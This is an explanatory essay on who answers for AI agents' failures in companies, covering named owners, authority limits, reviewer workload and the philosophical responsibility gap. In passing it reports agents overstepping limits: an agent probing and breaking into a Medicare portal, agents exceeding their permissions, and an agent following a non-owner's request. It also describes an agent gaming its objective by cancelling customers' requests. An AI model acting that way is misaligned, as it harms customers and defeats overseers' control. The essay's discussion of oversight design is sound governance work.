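The guests are not parties to this contract, and it does not change what the hotels owe them or who has to explain the failure to them. Optus depended on Cisco's routers, Singtel's exchange and Nokia's work on the firewall, but its chief executives still had to explain the outages. The hotel group's chief executive may well be blameless and can truthfully say that the developer's software failed, but guests who arrive at midnight to find no room will still expect an answer from the hotel.

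The chief executive also has to answer for the group's own decisions to choose this developer, let the agent confirm bookings without a limit, and sign a contract that left the group with most of the loss. Some of these decisions might have been reasonable. Accepting a liability cap of A$200,000 could be reasonable for a cheap and useful service, as long as somebody had worked out how much the agent could cost the group in a bad weekend.

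The group may find it harder to explain the failure than to pay for it. It would have its own booking records, but the developer might hold the logs that show why the agent treated the rooms as free. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a warning from Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, that if OpenAI could not see its own agent probing another organisation's system in real time, companies using agents should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. A security company has an interest in giving this warning, but the Medicare dates support it. A customer's executives would be wise to insist on access to the logs and a deadline for the developer to report faults. OpenAI took 30 days to tell a national government about a break-in, and a hotel group without a deadline in its contract could wait longer.

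Banks, insurers and superannuation trustees have less freedom to leave these matters to their suppliers. APRA's operational risk standard, CPS 230, has applied since July 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of relying on important service providers and makes the board ultimately accountable for overseeing operational risk. A bank that bought the faulty hardship agent could not satisfy APRA by pointing to the developer's marketing claims.

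Bayer Rosmarin's rule is clear about the hotel group's executives, because the agent dealt with guests in the group's name. It is less clear about the developer's executives, whose company the guests may never have heard of. A rule based only on whose name the agent used would leave them out, but they have to answer for the product they sold. If the same fault affected 300 other customers, they would have much more to explain than any one hotel group.

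## What would a human owner for every agent have to do?

According to Information Age, Bayer Rosmarin also said in her speech that each agent should have clear objectives and an accountable human owner, meaning a named employee who answers for that agent inside the company. She said the agent should work within the company's policies, its risk appetite and a "delegation of authority". In her view, the company should decide when the agent must hand a decision to a person and how to alert the owner when something goes wrong.

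Large companies already use much the same approach to manage staff who can spend money. The advice is easy to state, but how much work it would take only becomes clear when someone lists the owner's daily tasks.

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle claims for damaged or stolen household goods. The agent compares each claim with the customer's policy, then pays it, refuses it or passes it to a person. It handles 10,000 claims a month. Its owner is a manager in the claims department.

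### Turning the advice into records

The owner would have to write down the agent's objective, including what the agent is for and how the insurer will measure success. "Settle claims faster" would be dangerous. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to reduce customers' waiting times and starts cancelling their unresolved requests. A better objective would be to pay valid claims in full within five days, with wrong refusals and overpayments both counting as failures.

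The insurer also needs a register that lists each agent, its owner and a deputy for when the owner is on leave. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is optional advice for New South Wales government agencies, recommends an owner from the business side for an agent that deals with customers and one from IT for an agent that runs technical systems. It also recommends a process for changing the owner, since an agent can keep running after its owner leaves.

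Bayer Rosmarin said companies must make sure that the agent "understands" their policies and risk appetite. Policies written for people are often too vague. "Take care with vulnerable customers" doesn't define who is vulnerable, so the insurer would need a more specific instruction, such as to refer every claim that mentions family violence or a recent death. The insurer would also need to state its risk appetite in numbers. If the board accepts wrong refusals in no more than five of every 1,000 claims, the owner can tell when the agent has exceeded that limit.

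She also said that a company must define the agent's delegation of authority as well as its "authorisation". Authorisation is what the computer systems let the agent do, and delegation is what the company has decided it may do. The claims agent might use a payment system that can send A$50,000, even though the insurer wants it to settle claims of no more than A$2,000 by itself. The insurer should write that limit into a schedule of authority, like those it keeps for managers. It should also set the payment system to block anything larger, because a model can misapply a written instruction but can't bypass a properly built block.

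In May 2026 the Governance Institute of Australia, with Mallesons and others, published a white paper on AI agents. It recommends that boards and executives approve a statement of authority for each agent, covering the decisions it may make, its financial limits and the matters reserved for people. Bell thinks directors cannot delegate their own powers to AI, but approving these statements would not do that.

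The schedule also needs a daily limit, because a limit on each payment does not limit the total. If a fraudster tricked the agent into paying 300 false claims of A$1,900 overnight, the insurer would lose A$570,000 even though every payment was within the agent's authority. Digital NSW adds that agents must not be able to change their own limits.

Escalation needs a list of triggers. The insurer's list might include claims above A$2,000, signs of fraud, vulnerable customers and any refusal that a customer disputes. Evans and colleagues advise boards to set "bright lines" that agents may never cross alone, for example in decisions with serious legal consequences. They also advise boards to record which actions need a person's approval and which need only monitoring.

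Finally, the alert should show the owner what the agent did, what information it used and which rule it triggered. The alert should also set a deadline, and the agent should do nothing more on the claim until somebody decides. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours, which is a good reason to send an alert to a named person and then to the deputy. The insurer should keep the owner's decision and reasons with the agent's log, in case the customer challenges the result.

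### The owner's hours

Suppose the agent escalates 4% of its 10,000 claims a month, and the owner spends 15 minutes on each of those 400 claims. That takes 100 hours. The owner must also check some of the 9,600 claims that the agent settles alone, because the agent will not escalate mistakes it makes without any sign of doubt. Checking one in 40 of these, at ten minutes each, adds 240 claims and 40 hours. A full-time employee in Australia works about 145 hours a month after leave and public holidays, so this one agent would take up nearly all of the owner's time.

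| Claims a month | Escalation rate | Escalated claims | Other claims checked | Owner's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 240 | 140 |
| 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 480 | 280 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 230 | 238 |
| 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 | 460 | 477 |

A hailstorm could double the number of claims within a week, and a change to the underlying model could double the escalation rate overnight. If the number of claims doubled and the insurer gave the owner no help, the owner would have to cut each review roughly in half, to less than eight minutes for an escalated claim. An owner who stopped checking the other claims would still have only 11 minutes for each escalated one.

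The insurer could add reviewers, let claims wait, or raise the agent's payment limit to A$5,000. Raising the limit is probably the worst choice, because people would be reviewing less of the agent's work just after conditions had changed. It is also the most tempting, because it would reduce escalations immediately and cost nothing that month, so someone other than the overworked owner should have to approve it.

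Digital NSW suggests that one person should own no more than three to five agents by default. That is a sensible guard against giving one manager 60, but the number of agents is a crude measure of work, since an agent that books meeting rooms might need an hour of attention a month. The insurer would do better to estimate before launch how many hours each agent will need, and update the estimate whenever the volume or the escalation rate changes.

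### How well do people review automated decisions?

An owner with enough time may still miss mistakes because of automation bias. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), defines this as the tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has been reliable in the past.

The effect can be large even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

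The finding comes from an experiment on reading mammograms, so it may not apply to the everyday work of reviewing insurance claims. An escalated claim also arrives with a sign that something may be wrong, which should make the owner more alert. The finding is more worrying for claims the owner checks at random, because most of them will be fine and the agent will have given a plausible reason for every decision.

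Suppose a fault gives customers the wrong result in 1% of the claims that the agent settles alone, or about 96 claims a month. If the owner checks one claim in 40 and recognises every faulty one, the owner has about a 9% chance of finding none in a month. If the owner recognises only half of them, the chance rises to about 30%.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on that oversight. By that standard, the insurer could not defend its agent simply by naming an owner.

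In the white paper, SEEK, an Australian job-advertising company, describes the practical difficulties it has had supervising agents. Agents make too many decisions for people to review them all, and a single supervisor may not have the expertise to judge every part of an agent's work. Supervisors also get into the habit of deferring to the agent. SEEK is considering requiring employees to show that they can supervise simple agents before they take charge of more powerful ones. Mallesons adds that a reviewer may struggle to spot an error the agent made much earlier in its work. An owner who sees only the final recommendation could approve a refusal without learning that the agent had read the wrong customer's policy.

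Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to require human approval for important steps, such as irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight remains effective. The insurer could run such an audit by adding claims with known mistakes to the owner's queue and counting how many the owner catches. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of luggage. If the owner missed half of the planted mistakes, the insurer would know that its safeguard was much weaker than it appeared from the register.

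### What Australian companies do

Australia Post avoids much of this difficulty by limiting where it uses agents. Rhys Weekley told the summit that it was "being really careful", and that it was not close to using agents for some purposes because it lacked the right controls and transparency. It has started in areas such as software engineering, where people have established ways to test whether the work is correct. This order is sensible because a test can catch an agent's faulty code before anybody relies on it, whereas a customer whose claim an agent has wrongly refused may simply give up.

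Weekley's warning about access rights applies to the claims agent. If the agent worked through a claims manager's account, it could open every medical report and bank record that the manager could, including thousands the manager would never open. The log would also show the manager's name beside the agent's decisions. Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) suggests that such arrangements are common. Among the organisations surveyed, 31% let agents operate under a person's identity and 43% used shared service accounts. As a result, 68% could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, which an owner must be able to do to review an agent's work.

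SEEK says companies should give an agent the narrowest access it needs for a task and withdraw it when the task is done. But SEEK lets any employee build agents on an internal platform, and those agents can potentially reach whatever that employee is allowed to see. SEEK reduces the danger by starting everybody with minimal permissions and expanding them after an assessment. But an employee's access is a poor upper limit for an agent if, as Weekley suspects, companies have been giving employees too much access.

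Telstra has gone further towards Bayer Rosmarin's model. Its *Building Trust in the Age of AI* says the company registers every AI system, names an owner for each and sends those with a higher impact to a review council. At the time, Telstra was testing a "control plane", a company-wide platform for monitoring its AI models. iTnews' *Telstra's new control tool to deliver more "disciplined" AI* describes a tool that gives "real-time visibility of AI performance, risk and cost". According to iTnews' *Telstra pushes forward with agentic AI plans*, a Telstra executive said a planned pilot of agents made with Salesforce's software would focus on how to observe the agents, run them securely and "take them offline".

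Telstra's plans cover the important mechanisms, but its public statement does not include the number of systems per owner or how often an owner has stopped one. Those figures would show whether its owners are really in control.

### How many companies name an owner?

The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), a report by Ivanti, which sells IT management software. Ivanti surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, including Australia, in February and March 2026. Of these, 85% said every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said accountability was clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% of them reported that every agent and workflow had an owner but did not say accountability was clear.

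The 85% is also probably too high for companies as a whole. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about, based on a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit cybersecurity group. A company can't name an owner for an agent it doesn't know it has. Ivanti's respondents may have been thinking only of registered agents, and the question did not cover agents that marketing or finance staff had set up for themselves.

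In the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% of respondents said an action beyond an agent's permitted scope needed human approval, 24% said it had to be logged and only 11% said their systems blocked it automatically. If the insurer only logged a forbidden payment, the owner might not see it until after the money had gone. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found in another survey that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations.

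Companies also disagree about which department should own an agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) covers the January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals on which Aembit's report is based. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner. Another 15% were unsure. Digital NSW would assign a customer-facing agent to the business side, the least common of the three answers.

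*Australian firms race ahead on AI despite oversight gaps* (Sugue, 2026) describes an Australian survey of 154 technology leaders and engineers at organisations with more than 500 employees. Only 9% said they could follow the behaviour of their AI applications from end to end. A quarter could detect problems quickly, 23% could find the cause in near real time and 17% could fix the problem quickly. Responsibility was often split between teams. At most of these organisations, an owner who received an alert might therefore be unable to find out what caused it.

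All of these surveys have a commercial connection. Token Security commissioned the survey of 418 people, Zenity the one on exceeded permissions, and Avocado and Dynatrace the Australian one. Alarming results help these companies and Aembit sell their products or services, so the exact percentages deserve some scepticism. But Ivanti had no obvious reason to exaggerate the 85%, and the gap between naming an owner and having clear accountability is consistent with the other findings.

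### Bayer Rosmarin's interest in the advice

Aigentsphere, the company Bayer Rosmarin co-founded, sells software for most of the steps she recommended. *Aigentsphere*, the National AI Centre's entry on the company in a government directory, describes a central inventory of a customer's agents. Customers can assign an owner to each agent, set risk thresholds, monitor performance and costs, receive alerts and keep an audit trail. Aigentsphere also sells advice on designing the rules that the software helps enforce.

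In April, Pollock (2026) reported in *Australian AI agent management and governance platform raises $4 million* that Main Sequence had led Aigentsphere's seed round, an early investment to help it expand in Australia and the United States. Several large companies, which Aigentsphere did not name, were trying the software. According to Main Sequence, the first began in November 2025 and later signed a three-year contract. It also says that in one early deployment the software found a compliance problem that testing had missed, which let the customer correct the harm and retrain the agent. This is weak evidence that the product works, because Main Sequence has money in the company and did not name the customer.

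Quinton Anderson, the other co-founder and the chief executive, is a former chief information officer of Optus. Main Sequence named Bayer Rosmarin as chair in May 2026, five months after she started running Australian Unity. Information Age called her a co-founder in its report on her speech in October but did not mention her role as chair. Neither Main Sequence nor Information Age gives the size of her stake.

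Her advice closely matches a product in which she has an interest, and executives who hear it should know that. Her interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and two governments that aren't selling monitoring software call for similar oversight. Digital NSW published very similar advice in October 2025. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum*, a technical standard for federal agencies, says they must monitor each agent continuously and should set up a "control tower" to oversee all of them.

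Her interest is a reason to ask what the advice leaves out. Her quoted remarks don't mention the owner's workload, and software can supply a register, a threshold and an alert but not 140 hours of a competent person's time.

### The moral crumple zone

An owner without enough time or control may be useful to the company mainly as somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human protects a technological system by taking the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it.

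One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at the kind of flying they had to do.

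The insurer's owner could end up in a similar position. Suppose that after the hailstorm the owner has less than eight minutes to read a valid A$9,000 claim and approves its refusal. The log shows the owner's name, the time and the click, but not the other 799 escalated claims that month or the email in which the owner asked for another reviewer. The insurer could truthfully tell the customer that a person had reviewed the decision, and then discipline that person. Good records can therefore make unfair blame easier unless they also cover the owner's workload and requests for help.

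IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives worldwide, and two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Their organisations averaged 54 incidents in the previous year in which people had to correct an agent's unintended or harmful action. IBM sells technology for managing AI, so it benefits from these results.

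Bayer Rosmarin's rule partly protects owners, because executives who appoint an owner must still answer for the agent. But it gives the claims manager no way to stop an executive from shifting the blame. After the 2025 outage, the union warned Optus not to do this.

Supporters of human owners can reply that a bad version of the role is no reason to abandon it. Without an owner, a customer's complaint about the agent might pass between claims, IT and the developer for months. The remedy is to give owners authority, time and the power to stop the agent. The claims manager should be able to lower the agent's payment limit without asking anyone and refuse to take on an agent that nobody has tested properly. The insurer should also provide more reviewers or slow the agent down when the queue grows, for example by having it stop taking new claims whenever more than 60 escalated ones are waiting.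 An owner with these powers who ignored a clear warning would deserve some blame. Even a careful owner may be unable to catch some mistakes, and philosophers disagree about whether anybody can fairly be blamed for those.

The power to stop an agent is often the weakest of the three. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, found in its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Evans and colleagues say that a company should be able to shut down an agent immediately without specialist knowledge, and should test the shutdown as it would any other emergency plan.

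The owner also needs people to do the work after the agent stops. If each claim takes a person 15 minutes, 10,000 claims a month would take 2,500 hours, or about 17 full-time employees. If the insurer had already laid off those employees, switching off a faulty agent would leave about 450 more households waiting every working day.

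## Is it fair to hold people responsible for what an agent did unforeseen?

An owner with enough time, authority and information can still miss a mistake that nobody foresaw. Bayer Rosmarin called it "very clear" that executives and directors are accountable for anything that acts in the company's name, and she made no exception for unforeseen actions in her quoted remarks. Some philosophers have argued for more than twenty years that nobody can fairly be held responsible for certain harms that machines cause.

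### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its best-known form. It has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control some of what it does.
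3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm that results from those actions.

The first premise fits how people think about ordinary products. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because the user had no reason to expect it. Users learn what a product will do from its instructions, written or implied, and this passes control to them.

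A machine that changes as it is used upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had since adjusted its own settings. The delay was also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

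Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. His argument is much stronger about blame than about liability, because the law often makes companies pay even when they are not at fault, as Australian consumer law does.

Many of today's AI agents run on models that, unlike the lift, do not keep learning while in use. The second premise is still plausible for them, because they encounter emails, websites and error messages that nobody anticipated. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to agents and concludes that one could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because developers, deployers and users all lack "complete control". But people are responsible for dogs, lorries and staffs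 of 5,000 without having complete control over them. The conclusion depends on showing that people lack *enough* control, which is harder to establish.

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the army about the aircraft's limits, and they could not predict the choices of a system that learns. The commanding officer's orders influenced but did not determine what the aircraft did. The aircraft cannot be held responsible either, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

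Sparrow concluded that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He therefore shares Bayer Rosmarin's belief that somebody must be accountable, but he doubts that it is always fair to hold the person in charge responsible.

### Is the decision to deploy enough?

One reply is that people do control the decision to deploy an unpredictable system. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) compares this to drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to avoid a crash is still indirectly to blame, because they could have prevented it while sober. Similarly, the engineers who designed a self-driving car may be indirectly to blame for a crash if they were negligent.

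*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes a similar view of managers. If a car company's manager puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, people can legitimately blame that manager for what follows.

Sparrow anticipated this reply and accepted it for artillery, since an officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells may miss. But he thought it odd to treat a weapon that selects its own targets as merely inaccurate. The more a weapon really chooses, the greater the danger of blaming the officer for the weapon's choice. Matthias similarly thought that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but that this is different from being responsible for what the lift did on a particular day.

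The reply does justify blame, but only for people who made a bad decision. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks contrast the drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. She is not to blame, however terrible the result. A company that tested its agent thoroughly, limited its powers and watched it closely is more like the sober driver. If the agent still does harm, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it an accident and Matthias would call it a responsibility gap, but they would agree that nobody is to blame.

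Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed, and they argue that blame can't be fitting if it is impossible, because there can't be a reason to do something impossible. Matthias could accept this, because he argued that blaming people would be unjust, not that blame was still fitting.

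The philosopher Christian List, whom they quote, gives a stronger defense of the gap. He points out that there is "no guarantee" that the humans' total responsibility will match what a person would bear for the same act. Suppose a small oversight in an agent's instructions leads it to publish 600 patients' medical records. A person who published them deliberately would deserve severe blame, but the employee who wrote the instructions deserves only a little.

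Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this is the wrong comparison, because today's machines lack moral understanding and are more like young children. They are right that when a machine can't be blamed, it doesn't follow that somebody else must be. But anyone who put a young child in charge of medical records would have to justify that decision.

### Large organisations had the problem first

Another reply is that AI has merely given an old problem a new form. Political theorists call it the problem of many hands. A large organisation can do serious harm through many small contributions, none bad enough to deserve much blame. The Optus data breach may be an example, if the regulator is right that it followed a series of separate lapses between 2018 and 2021. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap comes down either to this problem or to the question of whether a group can itself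 be responsible. If it can, people may be able to blame the company even when they cannot fairly blame anyone who works there.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies and companies had responsibility gaps long before learning machines. They think AI makes the gaps worse because it involves more people and its reasoning is often opaque. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes harms by agents to which developers, platform operators and the people who maintain an agent's add-on skills all contribute, in proportions that nobody planned and with no one's share large enough to justify blame.

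Two other philosophers, Simpson and Müller, accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms. They compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everybody took proper care. Society tolerates this if the risks are as low as the technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for AI. They also object to leaving that decision to technical experts, who may honestly think they did enough when the public would disagree.

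The problem's age is therefore a reason to look at how organisations already deal with it, not to ignore it. One of their main methods is to put somebody in charge who must answer for the whole.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four responsibility gaps and propose changing organisations as well as software to address them.

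| Gap | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm, so everyone has a good excuse | Make sure at least one person understands the system's limits and their own duty to deal with them |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions, such as a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis | Make sure users understand how the system works and what their own part is |
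| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain a decision to the public because contractors or data specialists shaped it | Keep officials able and willing to understand the system and answer for it |
| Active responsibility | Engineers or managers do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it | Give them the knowledge, opportunity and incentive to prevent harm |

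Matthias and Sparrow described the culpability gap, which is the only one about blame. The two accountability gaps concern the duty to explain, and a company can do a lot to close them even when nobody could have foreseen what an agent did. *AUDITA* (2026), for example, targets the culpability and public accountability gaps by proposing audit records that investigators could use to work out what caused a harm involving several agents. Such records can help investigators find a culprit nobody had identified, but only if somebody failed to take reasonable care.

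### Answering because of the office

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care. He might answer only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

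Kiener thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because if the lorry drives itself, the software engineers, testers, compliance staff and users may all have to answer for what it does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case that fits this view, in which an agent carried out a request from someone who was not its owner. The paper discusses whether the fault lies with that person, the agent or the developers who had let it run any command on the computer. Each can blame the others, so Bayer Rosmarin's rule helps by settling who has to answer first.

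Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive, and other philosophers think people answer only for what reflects their own judgment. His account also doesn't fully cover executives. A chief executive who joined a month after the company launched an agent may not have caused anything it did.

The better justification for holding that chief executive responsible is that they accepted the job, along with its pay and the power to change or stop the agent. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens similarly suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do.

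Suppose, for comparison, that a government official emails 2,000 visa applicants' passport details to the wrong address, and the minister resigns. The minister is acknowledging that they must answer for the department's failures, including those they knew nothing about. They are not confessing to sending the email or to supervising the official badly.

The approach works only where somebody holds such an office. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that military commanders may fill some gaps this way, but that other cases of AI harm involve nobody with a comparable role. Bayer Rosmarin's claim avoids this difficulty because companies always have directors.

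Sparrow's worry about fairness remains, because accountability includes bearing consequences as well as explaining. It is fair to require a blameless chief executive to explain, apologise and put things right. Losing a bonus can also be fair if the contract made it depend on results. But a ban or public condemnation implies that the person did wrong. Resignation falls in between, since the public may take it as a confession even when the person meant only to accept the duties of the job.

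### A warning and a surprise

Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to read customers' emails and switch off the power at homes they are leaving. In March, a call-centre supervisor sends the chief executive 11 examples of the agent confusing flat 3 at number 12 with flat 12 at number 3. The chief executive thanks her and does nothing. In May, the agent makes the same mistake and cuts off the power to a man who relies on an oxygen machine, and he spends a week in hospital.

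The chief executive did not foresee what would happen to this man, but knew about this kind of mistake and could have paused the agent. That is enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, so Matthias's argument does not excuse the chief executive.

Suppose the company had corrected the error, and outside testers had then run 200,000 old emails through the agent without a single wrong disconnection. The agent texts customers a warning the day before it disconnects them, and it skips every home on a register of customers who depend on medical equipment. A woman writes that she is moving out but "leaving the lights on" for her father next door, whose bill she also pays. The agent takes this as a request to end his supply too. Her father came home from hospital with an oxygen machine the day before, is not yet on the register and misses the text. When engineers later run the same email 10,000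 times, the agent makes the mistake four times.

It is hard to find anyone to blame for this. The company knew its agent would make some mistakes, but Matthias argued that a statistic about a machine's overall performance does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. It does help people judge the decision to use the agent. If employees used to cut off the wrong home once in every 5,000 requests, the company had good reason to think the agent was safer.

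Bayer Rosmarin was right if she meant that the chief executive must answer for what happened in both cases, but if she meant that the chief executive is to blame in both, she was wrong about the second. The man's family cannot tell from his injuries whether the company ignored a warning or had terrible luck. They need somebody to show them the tests, the supervisor's email if there was one, and what the company did about it. If executives had to answer only when they were to blame, they could decide for themselves whether to say anything.

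Surprise also stops being an excuse once a company learns what its agent did. After the second accident, the company knows that the agent can misread such an email, so it would have much less excuse if that happened again. The people at OpenAI may not have foreseen the Medicare break-in, but they can still be blamed for waiting 30 days to report it after they found out.

### Should the agent itself be liable?

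Some proposals would fill the gap by making an AI system a legal person, as a company is, so that it could own money and pay for the harm it caused. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace one version, "electronic personhood", to a European Parliament resolution on robotics.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for holding an AI system accountable when nobody can find its owner. Such an agent could become important to a network that many people depend on, and a search for a responsible human might fail. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests extending responsibility to agents when tracing it to people becomes impractical.

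When a company does own the agent, legal personality could shield the people behind it from liability, as Rajagopalan warned. Suppose a lender sets up its agent as a separate legal person with A$50,000 in the bank. The agent earns the lender millions, then wrongly seizes 90 borrowers' cars and owes them A$2 million. The borrowers share the A$50,000 while the lender keeps its profits.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reply that people who use an artificial agent to escape blame are to blame for doing so. That is true, but blaming them would not pay the borrowers the other A$1.95 million. Parliament could make the lender cover the shortfall or buy insurance without making the agent a person. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would likewise put the duty of care on the people and companies behind the agent.

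Legal personality for agents would not replace blame either. If Sparrow is right that punishment requires suffering, taking money from software punishes nobody unless its owner bears the loss. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that new rules about who pays can distract from who should have prevented the harm, and that rich companies may absorb the cost. The case for legal personality is strongest when an agent has no traceable owner, but even then victims would get nothing unless the agent had money.

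Matthias argued in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that society cannot close the gap without confronting technology giants such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

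## Does making executives answer personally change what companies do?

Making executives answer for an AI agent might not make the agent safer, even if it is fair. The practical argument for the rule is that executives will do more to prevent a failure if they expect to bear some of the consequences. The best evidence, from banks and company accounts, suggests that personal accountability makes senior people more careful, but there is little proof that it reduces the number of failures.

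### The deterrence argument

Suppose an airline executive will earn a A$50,000 bonus if an AI agent that rebooks stranded passengers is running by December. Two more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%, but she would miss the deadline. If a failure would cost her A$3 million in pay and future earnings, the testing is worth A$120,000 to her (4% of A$3 million), so she has good reason to wait. If there is an even chance that anyone would trace the failure to her decision, the testing is worth A$60,000. If the airline or an insurer would also cover half of her loss, it is worth A$30,000, and she does better by launching on time.

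Few executives make this calculation, and many would wait simply because they didn't want to leave passengers at the wrong airport. But the example shows that deterrence works only if the executive can affect the risk, somebody notices the failure and connects it to her, the consequences are likely as well as severe, and nobody else absorbs most of them. The threat won't prevent faults that reasonable precautions couldn't have prevented, though it might make her avoid agents altogether.

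### Bank executives in Britain

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. Regulators can fine managers who don't, a power that Australia's Financial Accountability Regime largely lacks.

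The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) included a survey of 140 banks and insurers. Of those that replied, 96% of firms and 94% of senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 financial institutions concerned. The sample was still large enough to be informative. A bigger problem is that firms were answering their own regulator, which acknowledged this and advised caution.

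It also cited an independent survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These employees had less reason to overstate the regime's benefits, but the survey expanded to cover more staff over the period and had no comparison group of companies outside the regime.

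Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents for which they had cut somebody's bonus, but the Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the regime had added anything to older rules on pay. In the four and a half years to October 2020, firms notified it of only 16 breaches of its conduct rules by senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts. The low number could mean senior managers behaved well or firms were reluctant to discipline them.

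The evidence from interviews is also mixed. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025) draws on interviews with people who had put the regime into practice or were subject to it. The interviewees all seemed to agree that accountability and record-keeping had improved, but they disagreed about whether the culture had. Firms had worked extremely hard on the regime in 2016, and the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. An industry survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

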